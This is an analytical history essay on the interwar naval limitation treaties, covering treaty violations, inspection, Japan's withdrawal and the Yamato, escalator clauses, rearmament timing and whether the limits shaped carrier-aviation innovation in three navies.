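These violations came up again in debates over the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May writes that sceptics pointed to the naval treaties as evidence that such agreements needed strict enforcement. Harold and Margaret Sprout had laid the basis for this argument in *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940), the first serious history of the conference. They praised the conference's boldness and credited it with preventing an arms race, but concluded that negotiators should settle the details, check that members complied and rely on goodwill as little as possible.

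Inspectors could have caught the false weights by visiting each newly finished cruiser, reading its draught at the bow and stern, measuring the oil in its tanks and comparing the result with the hull's dimensions. This would have taken a few days and exposed the *Zara*s, the *Takao*s and the *Mogami*s. Catching the *Sōryū* would have required a visit to the shipyard during construction, a much greater demand to make of a navy.

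It is less clear that the results of inspections would have changed anything. Britain in effect inspected the *Gorizia*, learned that the ship was overweight, and did nothing. It also had an expert's opinion that Japan was lying about the *Mogami*. A public report by neutral inspectors would have been harder to ignore than a confidential note from a dockyard, and the prospect of one might have deterred Italy from approving the design. But to act on such a report, governments would still have had to decide that an excess of about 1,700 tons was worth a crisis.

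Inspectors also could not have settled what the treaty meant. The Americans had explained why they thought 36,000 tons was legal for the *Lexington*, so nobody needed to board the ship to learn its weight. Settling that kind of disagreement required a body that could interpret the clause, and the treaty had none.

Insisting on inspection might also have prevented an agreement. Japan's admirals accepted the 60 per cent ratio only under heavy pressure, and foreign officers in their dockyards would have given the treaty's opponents another grievance. Without an agreement, the three largest navies could have gone on building capital ships of more than 40,000 tons each. The 20,000 tons of hidden cruiser weight seems tolerable by comparison.

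The sceptics of 1946 may still have been right about atomic weapons. A navy that cheated by 10 per cent gained slightly stronger cruisers, and its rivals had years to respond. A country that hid ten atomic bombs from an agreement to abolish them would have had ten more than anyone else, and bombs are much easier to hide than cruisers. The case for strict inspection therefore depended on how much damage a small violation could do. The naval treaties are poor evidence for the sceptics on that point, because the violations that other navies faced while the limits were in force were mostly small enough to tolerate.

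## Leaving the treaties and preparing for others to leave

A government that wanted bigger ships could leave the treaty and build them legally instead of lying about their weight. Lawful withdrawal means giving the required notice and keeping to the limits until they expire. Breakout is the rapid building that may follow. Japan did both, but a country could withdraw and then build nothing. The harder cases are preparations a navy makes before it is free to build, when it designs ships it may not yet lay down or chooses hulls it could later convert to another type.

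### Two years' notice

Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a member had to give notice by 31 December 1934. If no member did, the treaty would continue until two years after one gave notice, so a late notice would extend the treaty only by the length of the delay. A notice delivered in March 1935, for example, would have ended the treaty in March 1937.

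If one member gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, the treaty ended for everyone. This meant that no member had to observe limits that a rival had escaped, but also that one government could end the treaty even if the other four wanted to keep it. The text in Harding and Hughes also required all the members to meet within a year of the notice. The tonnage limits of the 1930 London treaty expired without notice on 31 December 1936 unless the members agreed otherwise.

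Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other members to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy.

In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would stay in force for another two years, which left time to negotiate.

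The notice also gave Japan's rivals time to prepare. A battleship took three or four years to build, and the treaties barred every member except France and Italy from laying one down before 1937. Japan's first new battleship entered service almost seven years after the notice.

### Japan leaves the London conference

The required meeting opened in London in December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for every navy, and said it wanted the ceiling low enough that it would have to scrap ships too.

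In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Norman Davis answered that equal fleets were still a ratio, only now an equal one. He argued that they would not make countries equally secure, because security also depended on distances, coastlines, bases and overseas possessions. Japan was far from its rivals and had less to defend, so an equal fleet would give it much more than it needed.

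Davis defined equal security as each country's superiority in its own waters. But the 5:3 ratio gave the United States a slightly larger advantage than the Japanese navy thought an attacker needed to win in the western Pacific, so the Japanese could reasonably reply that the treaties had given them less security than Davis claimed.

The Japanese delegation left the conference on 15 January 1936. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, finds that hardly anyone was alarmed. American and British leaders were sure they could win a naval race, and the *Los Angeles Times* cheerfully welcomed one. Papers Past's *Naval Limitation* reported that the other delegations carried on without Japan.

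Other countries besides Japan disliked ratios. Davis told the Senate, in testimony on ibiblio, that only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the existing limits on total tonnage. Japan's walkout had no legal effect on the old treaties, which bound Japan until December 31, 1936.

### The *Yamato*

Japanese designers had started on a much larger battleship before the government gave notice. According to Navypedia, they prepared 24 designs in 1934 and 1935, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons. By October 1935 they had settled on nine 18.1-inch guns and a speed of 27 knots, and they finished the design in March 1937. The navy ordered the *Yamato* that month and laid the keel on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits expired.

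Japan could not afford to match the American fleet in numbers, so it hoped to build battleships that were individually stronger. The *Yamato*'s designers expected American battleships to stay narrow enough for the Panama Canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide. The *Yamato* was almost 128 feet wide. To match it, the United States would have had to build ships that could not use the canal, and so could not move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

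The treaty banned members from building or acquiring a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, but it allowed them to design one. Japan could therefore lawfully design the *Yamato* in preparation for exceeding the limit after it expired. Britain was also designing battleships before 1937, but these were designed to stay within 35,000 tons. It laid down two of them on 1 January 1937, the first day it could.

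Foreign governments knew some of this. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 18 December that the naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships of 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had also told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns, probably on specially built ships. The treaty, which was in force for another two weeks, prohibited mounting such guns on any new ship but not testing them on land.

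The warning was nearly right about the guns, but it did not settle the question of their size. Japan always called them the "special type 40 cm", which suggested a 16-inch gun. According to NavWeaps, a message intercepted in October 1943 used the same false name and helped mislead the US Navy. American analysts did not correctly identify the guns as 18-inch until February 1944, from an aerial photograph.

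This secrecy did not violate the treaties, because Japan no longer had to declare anything. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain and Japan had stopped exchanging information about warship construction when the treaties expired (Hansard, 1937).

### Tenders and liners that could become carriers

Japan also prepared to exceed its carrier limit by building ships that it could quickly convert into carriers. The table lists seven of them. References differ by a month or two on some conversion dates.

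| Carrier | Begun as | Keel laid | Conversion began | Carrier ready | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryūhō* | submarine tender *Taigei* | April 1933 | December 1941 | November 1942 | 31 |
| *Chitose* | seaplane tender | November 1934 | January 1943 | end of 1943 | 30 |
| *Shōhō* | submarine tender *Tsurugizaki* | December 1934 | end of 1940 | about end of 1941 | 30 |
| *Zuihō* | submarine tender *Takasaki* | June 1935 | January 1940 | December 1940 | 30 |
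| *Chiyoda* | seaplane tender | December 1936 | about January 1943 | end of 1943 | 30 |
| *Jun'yō* | liner *Kashiwara Maru* | March 1939 | bought February 1941 | May 1942 | 53 |
| *Hiyō* | liner *Izumo Maru* | November 1939 | bought February 1941 | July 1942 | 53 |

As carriers, the seven displaced more than 100,000 tons, compared with the 81,000 that the treaty had allowed Japan for all its carriers.

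The five tenders belonged to the navy, so the ban in Article XIV on preparing merchant ships for armament did not cover them. The 1930 treaty had its own rules for support ships and exempted those that had no armour or torpedoes, could not land aircraft and had a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. Exempt ships that could launch aircraft could operate at most three.

A 20-knot ship made a poor carrier, but the speed limit was easy to get around because engines could be replaced. The yards replaced the diesels in the three submarine tenders with destroyer turbines, which raised the *Zuihō* to about 28 knots. The hulls, however, needed the right size and shape from the start. Building a slow tender on a hull suited to a fast carrier therefore exploited a loophole and prepared Japan to exceed the treaty limits later.

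The seaplane tenders are a more doubtful case. When the navy finished the *Chitose* in 1938, the ship could make about 29 knots and carried 24 seaplanes and four catapults. This far exceeded what the exemption allowed, but by then the exemption no longer mattered. If the navy had already planned this equipment when it laid the keel in 1934, it should have counted the *Chitose* as a warship.

The Japanese navy subsidised the two liners on condition that it could turn them into carriers, and their builders allowed for hangars and lifts. This broke no rule that bound Japan, because both ships were laid down in 1939, more than two years after Article XIV had expired. The United States, Britain and France had meanwhile renewed for themselves the article's ban on arming merchant ships.

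The conversions took longer than the word "convertible" suggests. The tenders took about a year each, and the liners took 15 to 17 months from the date of purchase. An American bomb damaged the *Ryūhō* in dry dock in April 1942, which partly explains its delay. When the war began, only the *Zuihō* and perhaps the *Shōhō* were ready.

The United States had made no such preparation, yet in 1943 it finished nine light carriers on hulls it had begun as cruisers. The first, the *Independence*, was ready about a year after the navy decided to convert it. Japan's planning gave it suitable hulls that it badly needed, but did not make the conversions much faster.

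### Keeping old destroyers

Other governments had prepared for a rival's shipbuilding by putting escalator clauses in the treaties, which let members exceed a limit, after giving notice, in response to building by others. The first was Article 21 of the 1930 treaty. Britain, the United States and Japan had accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines that France and Italy had not. If building by a country outside those limits threatened one of the three, that member could exceed its own limits after telling the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category.

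Nobody used the clause until the limits were about to expire. In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000, according to Papers Past's *Over Age Warships*. A minister had told Parliament that this meant another 37 ships, all more than twelve years old (Hansard, 1936). Many British destroyers of that age later escorted convoys in the Second World War.

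The United States "very reluctantly" kept 40,000 tons of its old destroyers, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*. Japan was entitled to keep about 28,000 tons, in proportion to its smaller allowance. But according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*, it wanted to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines. The submarines would have put Japan 30 per cent over its submarine limit.

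The clause allowed a country to respond only with an increase in the category the first country had named, which was destroyers. The U.S. State Department did not dispute Japan's right to decide that it needed the submarines, but said Japan would have to invoke Article 21 for them itself instead of adding them to its answer to Britain. The State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists notes exchanged between the governments as late as 30 December 1936, the day before the limits expired.

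The clause worked, allowing Britain to keep old destroyers in service without leaving the treaty. But this was an easy test, because keeping an old ship is cheaper and less alarming than building a new one, and each increase came only a few months before the treaty expired.

### The treaty of 1936

The United States, Britain and France signed the second London treaty on 25 March 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage, which most of the conference had refused to renew, and kept limits on the size and guns of each ship. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capital ships could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns, and carriers could weigh up to 23,000 tons. The signatories agreed to build no heavy cruisers before 1943.

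Members had to tell each other what they planned to build, instead of keeping to limits on total tonnage. Each government had to send its building programme in the first four months of the year, and each ship's dimensions, speed, horsepower, guns and torpedo tubes at least four months before laying the keel. If it made an important change to the design, the four months started again. The 1930 treaty had required fewer details, and only after work on the ship had begun.

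The notice was meant to stop governments from building ships in response to rumours. A navy that knew its rival was building a 35,000-ton ship would have no reason to build a 45,000-ton one just in case. Four months gave other navies time to change a design, but not to build anything in reply. The notice did not help against Japan, which had not signed.

The treaty dealt with outsiders through an escalator clause in Article 25. If a country outside the treaty authorised or built a ship over the limits, any member could notify the others that it meant to exceed the limits too. The members then had to consult and try to keep the increase small. After three months each member could act alone, unless they had agreed otherwise. Navy General Board, a naval history website unrelated to the American committee, says that all the members had to agree before any of them could exceed the limits, but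 the text does not require this.

### Fourteen inches or sixteen

Under a separate escape clause, the limit on guns would return from 14 inches to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Britain had pressed for the smaller gun, mostly to save money. American officers, who were suspicious of Japan, liked the smaller gun less.

According to the U.S. State Department, by January 1937 Britain could tell Japan that France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had also accepted the 14-inch limit on guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* that Japan first replied that it opposed limiting the size of guns without limiting the number of ships. The objection was serious, because Japan could not afford as many ships as its rivals, but it was also convenient,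 because the *Yamato*'s designers had settled on 18.1-inch guns more than a year earlier.

Japan formally refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns on 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline, according to Anthony Eden in Hansard (1937). The Americans asked Japan again, warning that President Franklin Roosevelt would soon have to choose between 14-inch and 16-inch guns. In June, Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan would refuse this request too.

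Japan's refusal affected the American and British ships very differently. The US Navy had designed the *North Carolina* to carry twelve 14-inch guns in three four-gun turrets, but had made sure that three-gun turrets with 16-inch guns would fit in the same spaces. After the refusal, it switched to the larger guns before laying the keel in October 1937.

Britain could not wait that long. It had laid down the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* on 1 January with ten 14-inch guns each. The Admiralty hoped to give the next year's ships 16-inch guns, but according to Navy General Board it had to order their main armament by late 1936 to stay on schedule. Japan would not say what it would do. The Admiralty therefore ordered 14-inch guns for three more ships, and by April it was too late to change.

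| | *King George V* | *North Carolina* | *Yamato* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keel laid | January 1937 | October 1937 | November 1937 |
| In service | December 1940 | April 1941 | December 1941 |
| Standard tons | nominally 35,000 | nominally 35,000 | over 60,000 |
| Main guns | ten 14-inch | nine 16-inch | nine 18.1-inch |
| Weight of one shell | 1,590 lb | 2,700 lb | about 3,220 lb |
| Weight of one full salvo | 15,900 lb | 24,300 lb | about 29,000 lb |
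| Speed in knots | 28 | 28 | 27 |

The *North Carolina*'s broadside was about 50 percent heavier than the *King George V*'s, but the British ship had thicker side armour. The American designers had planned their ship's armour to resist 14-inch shells, and by the time they changed the guns, it was too late to thicken it.

If only the guns matter, the American choice to leave room for a larger gun was clearly the better hedge, but the British choice saved time. The *Prince of Wales* and the *King George V* both fought the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, when a ship delayed for new guns might still have been under construction. The Americans could wait because they were not yet at war, but nobody knew in 1936 that they would have that time.

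The *Yamato*'s salvo was only about a fifth heavier than the *North Carolina*'s, although the *Yamato* was at least 70 per cent heavier as a ship. Much of the extra weight was armour, which the Japanese designed to resist 18-inch shells.

### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

By early 1938, reports of oversized Japanese battleships had reached the newspapers and Parliament, where one member asked Eden about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States sent Japan notes asking for an assurance that it was not building beyond the limits. A Japanese naval official said that giving such an assurance would be a step back towards "the yoke of the ratio system" (Papers Past, *Strong Cruisers*). Eden told Parliament that the Japanese government formally refused on 12 February (Hansard, 1938).

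Japan may have considered a compromise. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to say that it was building nothing over the limits, give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn the other powers before changing them. Japan could not truthfully have given the first assurance, because the *Yamato* had been under construction for months.

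The three governments had no proof that Japan was building oversized ships. France said it could not establish that Japan had begun any, and feared what would follow if the treaty's members abandoned the limits. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any outsider had exceeded them. He relied instead on Japan's refusal to give information. This stretched Article 25, which required an oversized ship and not just a suspicion of one, although the suspicion was correct.

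Hull wanted no upper limit on the size or guns of battleships. The British preferred a limit of about 40,000 tons. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, by then the professional head of the Royal Navy, warned that a ship more than 110 feet wide would not fit the navy's docks at home. On 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. The First Lord told Parliament that this was the lowest figure everyone would accept, and that Britain did not intend to exceed 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938).

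The United States used the new 45,000-ton limit for its *Iowa* class. Britain designed the *Lion* class at about 40,550 tons and laid down two ships in 1939, but never finished them. The escalator clause had let the democracies respond to larger foreign ships without abandoning all their own limits, though even 45,000 tons was far below what Japan was building. *Navy General Board* says that Britain and the United States expected Japanese ships of at least 43,000 tons. It gives the *Yamato*'s standard displacement as more than 69,000 tons, but that is closer to the ship's weight with much of its fuel aboard.

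### Yards, laws and building times

A country preparing for a rival's departure also needed shipyards. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1951), Japanese yards stayed busy between the wars while American ones were idle. This is fair for smaller ships, since the United States laid down no new destroyers between the end of its First World War programme and 1932, while Japan built dozens. But Japan finished no battleships between the *Mutsu* in 1921 and the *Yamato* in 1941, so the contrast is less fair there.

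American naval shipbuilding picked up under Roosevelt. In 1933 he used $238 million of public-works money to build 32 ships, including the carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. Dingman mistakenly says the money paid for three cruisers.

Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act in March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. The act authorised the US Navy to build up to the treaty limits, including 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines to replace old ones, but Congress still had to fund the ships each year. The treaty limits had become a target, which gave the navy's supporters an answer to critics who accused them of starting an arms race.

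Congress went far beyond the old limits only after Germany defeated France in June 1940. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of 19 July authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, more than the roughly 1,186,000 tons the treaties had allowed the United States across all the categories they capped.

| Ship | Keel laid | In service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yorktown* | May 1934 | September 1937 | 40 |
| *Wasp* | April 1936 | April 1940 | 48 |
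| *North Carolina* | October 1937 | April 1941 | 42 |
| *Washington* | June 1938 | May 1941 | 35 |
| *Iowa* | June 1940 | February 1943 | 32 |
| *Essex* | April 1941 | December 1942 | 20 |

American yards became much faster as they gained experience, workers and wartime priority. The *Essex*, a 27,100-ton carrier, took half as long to build as the *Yorktown*. Even so, no large ship that Congress authorised in the summer of 1940 could be ready by December 1941.

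### Did Britain and America rearm too slowly?

The historian John Maurer charges that they did, and the building times support him. Japan had announced in 1934 that it would leave, and a battleship or large carrier was known to take at least three years to build. If a programme like that of 1940 had started in 1937, it would have produced many of its ships before Pearl Harbor.

The usual budgetary explanation, that the Depression had left no money, fits the early 1930s, when most governments thought that cutting military spending would help recovery. It fits less well after 1933. Dingman points out that by the mid-1930s politicians had come to see deficit spending, even on warships, as a way to revive the economy. Roosevelt, for example, used public-works money for carriers.

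Britain had a stronger case because it had to arm against Germany and Italy as well as Japan, and the Royal Air Force competed for the same money. Britain also moved quickly once the limits expired. In January 1936, according to Navy General Board, the Admiralty approved a schedule to lay down ten new battleships by 1941. In 1937 British yards laid down five battleships and four large carriers, more than any other navy began that year. These ships would have totaled about 267,000 tons if all had been built to their treaty limits.

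By then Britain was short of industrial capacity as well as money. After fifteen years of treaty limits and few orders, its factories had lost many of the people and machines they needed and could not make heavy guns, turrets and armour fast enough. The Admiralty considered using four 15-inch turrets left over from the *Courageous* and *Glorious* to get one more battleship, and it ordered armour from Czechoslovakia. Britain could have paid firms to keep more workers and machines, but that would have meant preparing for a race that the treaties were supposed to prevent.

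The charge fits the United States better. It laid down one battleship in 1937, one in 1938 and no carrier in either year. The political reply is that Congress would not have voted for much more, because many members and voters wanted to stay out of any foreign war and a large programme looked like preparation for one. This explains the delay but does not show that it was harmless. Roosevelt might have asked for more in 1938, when the reports about Japan's battleships gave him a good argument.

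In 1941 Japanese planners estimated that their fleet had about 70 per cent of American strength, and that American building would reduce this to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The American building programme of 1940 therefore gave them a reason to attack soon. An earlier programme might have convinced them that war was hopeless, or led them to attack in 1939 or 1940.

The new battleships had little to do with Japan's early victories. On 7 December 1941 Britain had three *King George V*s in service and the United States had two *North Carolina*s, while the *Yamato* was nine days from commissioning. Of the ships Japan built after leaving the treaties, the carriers *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku* were the most useful. They were laid down in December 1937 and May 1938, and launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

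If the United States had spent more on rearmament in 1938, it would probably have bought more battleships, because the General Board still much preferred them to carriers.

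## Whether the treaties caused the innovation

The simplest reason to think the treaties helped aviation is that admirals preferred battleships. If navies had been free to build battleships in the 1920s, they would probably have spent money on them that went into cruisers and carriers instead. But this change in spending did not necessarily make navies more inventive, and even greater inventiveness would not necessarily have made them better at fighting.

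### Three claims

The most modest claim is that the treaties shifted effort from some weapons to others. Testing this requires comparing what navies planned before the limits with what they built under them, and ruling out other reasons for the change. The evidence is good for American cruisers and for the carrier *Wasp*, whose size was determined by the carrier tonnage the United States had left under its treaty limit. It is weaker for Japan's long-range bombers and oxygen torpedo, which its navy had other reasons to develop.

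A stronger claim is that the treaties raised the total amount of innovation. Suppose a navy has ten design teams and a treaty moves five of them from battleships to cruisers. Cruisers will improve faster and battleships more slowly, and the total may not change. Anyone making this claim therefore has to count the inventions the treaties prevented.

The American and British navies both seemed to be moving towards fast battleships when the Washington conference stopped them. According to Peeks (2015), in *The Cavalry of the Fleet*, British designers had designed the G3 in early 1921, a 48,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns, 14-inch side armour and a speed of 31 to 32 knots. No navy put nine 16-inch guns on a ship that fast until the *Iowa* entered service in 1943.

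The third claim is that the treaties made navies fight better. Testing it requires wartime results and a judgement about how each navy would have performed with the fleet it would have built without the treaties.

Torpedoes show why the claims have to be kept separate. The treaties left every navy free to improve them, and Japan produced the best in the world, but the Americans largely wasted the opportunity. The American Mark 14, a submarine torpedo, ran too deep and often failed to explode. In Acquisition Talk's *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (2019), Kuehn calls the idea behind it a good one and blames "a completely inadequate testing program", although the navy had the whole interwar period to run tests.

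### The historians' dispute

Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties did only harm. According to Roger Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Morison argued in *The Two-Ocean War* (1963) that "disarmament" left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, that the Americans suffered terrible losses recovering them, and that the navy would have been readier for war if the United States had never signed.

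Morison's argument assumes that Congress would have paid for what the treaties banned, but Andrade shows that it was unwilling to fund even what they allowed. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten proposed building up to the new London limits by 1936, including 69,000 tons of carriers, at a cost of more than $500 million. Congress took no action, and a bill of about $90 million for a carrier, two cruisers and four submarines also failed. In September 1931 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee talked to President Hoover and then told reporters that the navy did not need to reach treaty strength. "No wars are on now and no wars are in sight," he said, six days before Japan's army attacked in Manchuria.

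Andrade adds that the 1930 treaty favoured the United States. It held Britain and Japan roughly where they were while leaving the Americans, who had fallen behind, room to catch up. He concludes that naval planners found it far easier to adjust to the treaties than to neglect by Congress.

In comments to the U.S. Naval Institute, Kuehn calls it a myth that the Washington treaty had a "uniformly negative effect" on innovation. He is often cited for the opposite view to Morison's, but this claim is more careful because it leaves room for some negative effects. His book examines battleship reconstruction, the mobile base and the flying-deck cruiser. The navy never built the cruiser and had hardly any of the base by 1941, so two of his three cases are mainly evidence of new thinking. He also mentions a student's thesis on the General Board's role in designing the submarines that led to the very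 successful *Gato* class, and says such developments happened "in part because of" the treaty.

In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the chief of naval operations, responded directly to the treaty by recommending modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, 10,000-ton cruisers and more emphasis on carrier aviation to make up for the lost bases. His recommendations are evidence that the treaty influenced what the navy asked for. It had less influence on what the navy got, because President Coolidge told the navy to put the list in order of priority and cut its budget request.

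The historians Stephen Roskill and Sadao Asada emphasise that the treaties shifted competition to other types of warship. Costlow quotes Roskill's conclusion that the conference "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers, and Asada's that Japan took the world lead in designing heavy cruisers, which it intended as "substitutes" for battleships. Roskill also thought the limits encouraged the development of new destroyers and submarines. These claims are about where the effort went, and they could be true even if the total did not increase or the results were not worth having.

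Costlow is less careful. He says the new cruisers were sometimes called "battle cruisers" and were not constrained by the treaty, which in fact limited both their size and their guns. Two of his lessons are also in tension. He argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made, but also that this treaty pushed the competition into other weapons. If governments would have stopped building battleships anyway, they would have had the same money for cruisers without a treaty. Both lessons can be true only if the treaty stopped some ships that governments would otherwise have built.

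Other writers think that budgets and politics would have produced much the same fleets even without the treaties. Winston Churchill, who controlled British spending as chancellor of the exchequer, took this view in 1927, when he dismissed the quarrel at Geneva as one over "silly little cruisers" and said that reason and each country's economic circumstances were what really limited navies. In 1919, more than two years before the Washington conference met, Britain had already told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years.

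Differences in spending under the treaty also support this view. A review of the Pen & Sword history of the period notes that the United States let its fleet fall below the permitted level to save money, while Japan built up to its limit. Dingman reports that after the conference Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Britain and the United States had the same limits, so the limits cannot explain why Britain built so much more.

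The treaties' effects are hard to separate from those of tight budgets because the treaties also affected budgets. Costlow reports that Congress was reluctant to fund or modernise warships that a later agreement might restrict, and Coolidge had left three cruisers out of a budget for a similar reason. The treaties therefore caused some of the stinginess that writers contrast with them. It is hard to say how much, but Congress was already reluctant to pay for the 1916 programme before any treaty.

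### Three navies under one treaty

Carrier aviation offers a better test because three navies developed it under the same agreement. All three had to absorb new technology with less money and under arms treaties (Hone and Mandeles, *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, 1987). If the carrier limits had been the main influence on innovation, Britain and the United States should have done about equally well, since each was allowed 135,000 tons of carriers.

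Britain also started far ahead. It made the first carrier landing in 1917, on the *Furious*, and laid down the *Hermes*, the first ship designed as a carrier. According to Defense Media Network, it fitted all its capital ships with takeoff platforms for fighters and sent the United States plans for a purpose-built carrier. Yet by 1939, according to Tsukamoto's *Naval Air Operation*, Britain had obsolete carriers and aircraft and had fallen well behind both rivals. It never fully caught up in aircraft. Hone and colleagues describe a January 1945 raid on oil plants in Sumatra in which only 12 of the 124 British carrier planes were designed and built in Britain, and the rest were American.

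| | United States | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier limit in tons | 135,000 | 81,000 | 135,000 |
| Control of carrier aircraft | navy | navy | air force from 1918, shared from 1924, navy from 1939 |
| Large unfinished hulls to convert in 1922 | yes | yes | no |
| Aircraft on its largest carriers around 1930 | 78 or more | 60 | 48 |
| Other places to fly from in the expected war | few | Pacific islands | bases in Europe and the Mediterranean |

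#### Who controlled the aircraft

Britain created the Royal Air Force in 1918 and transferred the navy's pilots and aircraft to it. In 1924 the government formed a Fleet Air Arm under "dual control", in which the navy ran the carriers but the air force remained responsible for designing and producing their planes.

In a study for the Pentagon, Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles examined the consequences. According to van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997), which draws directly on their work, the officers who had experimented with carrier attacks left the navy all at once for the air force, where promotion depended on believing in strategic bombing. The Royal Navy therefore had no senior aviators comparable to Moffett and Reeves.

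Funding made this worse. The air force paid for naval planes out of a fixed budget, so each one meant one fewer for its own squadrons, and it consistently opposed giving carriers more capacity. The navy had little reason to design ships for aircraft it did not expect to get. A British admiral who wanted more planes had to persuade an often hostile Air Ministry, whereas Moffett could appeal to the president, Congress and the newspapers. He also encouraged popular films about naval flying.

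The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics also had its own budget, which it could spend on unglamorous equipment such as arresting gear and engine starters without defending each item every year. From the mid-1920s only aviators could command carriers and naval air stations, which gave them a path to senior rank. About 90 per cent of the navy's pilots were officers, according to Tsukamoto, so those who learned to fly in the 1920s could be captains and admirals by the 1940s.

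The Japanese navy kept its aircraft for a different reason. The army wanted to merge army and navy aviation, but a joint committee decided in 1920 that this was premature, and the navy resisted again in the 1930s. No outsider could overrule the navy, because its minister was always a serving officer and parliament had little influence. Political scientists such as Barry Posen have argued that peacetime armed forces rarely innovate unless civilians intervene. Civilian intervention did help American naval aviation, but British civilians had approved the arrangement that crippled British naval aviation, and Japanese naval aviation benefited from being left alone. The two successful navies, the American and the Japanese, both controlled their own aircraft.

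#### The older carriers

Starting early also put Britain at a disadvantage. The four carriers it had afloat or under construction in 1922 came to about 70,000 tons, more than half its treaty limit. Tsukamoto argues that the treaty held Britain back because the country had to make do with these ships and could not build large new ones to experiment with.

The treaty was less of an obstacle than this suggests. Even with all four ships, Britain had about 65,000 tons left, close to the 69,000 that the United States had after the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. It used 45,000 of this to convert the *Courageous* and *Glorious*. It could have scrapped the older four and replaced them at any time, since the treaty classed them as experimental and exempted them from the usual minimum age. Van Tol's explanation that Britain could not afford to replace them is more convincing.

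Costlow quotes a study that describes a less direct effect. The treaty led people to expect further limits, so the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians were hoping for major reductions. On this account, the treaty held British aviation back through its influence on politicians rather than through the 135,000-ton limit.

#### Learning from trials

Van Tol describes the British as learning "the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". Their experience with small carriers that held few aircraft led them to conclude that carriers could handle only a few. Because these ships could not handle large modern planes, designers limited planes to what the ships could take, and the navy planned its operations around those planes.

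The Americans began with an even worse ship, the *Langley*, so bad ships cannot be the whole explanation. Reeves found ways to operate more planes from it. The War College then used results from the fleet to revise the rules of its war games. Moffett accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in order to find out what worked.

The Japanese had a similar arrangement. The Naval Staff College studied how to use carriers, and an air group at Yokosuka tested the ideas. In 1928 the navy formed its First Carrier Division, whose carriers and destroyers trained regularly with the battle fleet. The navy also assigned units to work on a single tactic each, such as dive-bombing or torpedo attack, and shared the results with the rest.

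British naval officers had concluded from the First World War that aircraft were for helping to bring the enemy to battle and then directing the battleships' guns. They were not hostile to aircraft, but according to van Tol, their idea of what aircraft were for was so clear that it left little room for questions. The Royal Navy had no institution like the War College where officers could raise them, and a staff college posting did little for an officer's career.

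### What the comparison can show

The three navies' experience shows that limiting carrier tonnage did not by itself produce good carrier aviation. It also suggests that who controlled the aircraft and whether a navy regularly tested its ideas mattered a great deal. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* similarly says that the navies had much the same technical opportunities but differed in how well their institutions could use them. Italy fits the pattern too, since its air force controlled naval flying and the country never completed a carrier.

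The treaty bound all three navies, so comparing them cannot show an effect it had on all of them. If it had made each navy 20 per cent more inventive, the relative differences between them would be the same. Measuring that effect would require a similar navy outside the treaty, and there was none.

The treaty also affected the three countries differently. The United States and Japan had large, fast, unfinished hulls to convert, whereas Britain had to use smaller ships. The freeze on bases made carriers more important to the United States, which had few other ways of getting aircraft across the Pacific. So what looks like better American organisation may partly have been a greater need for carriers, which the treaty had increased.

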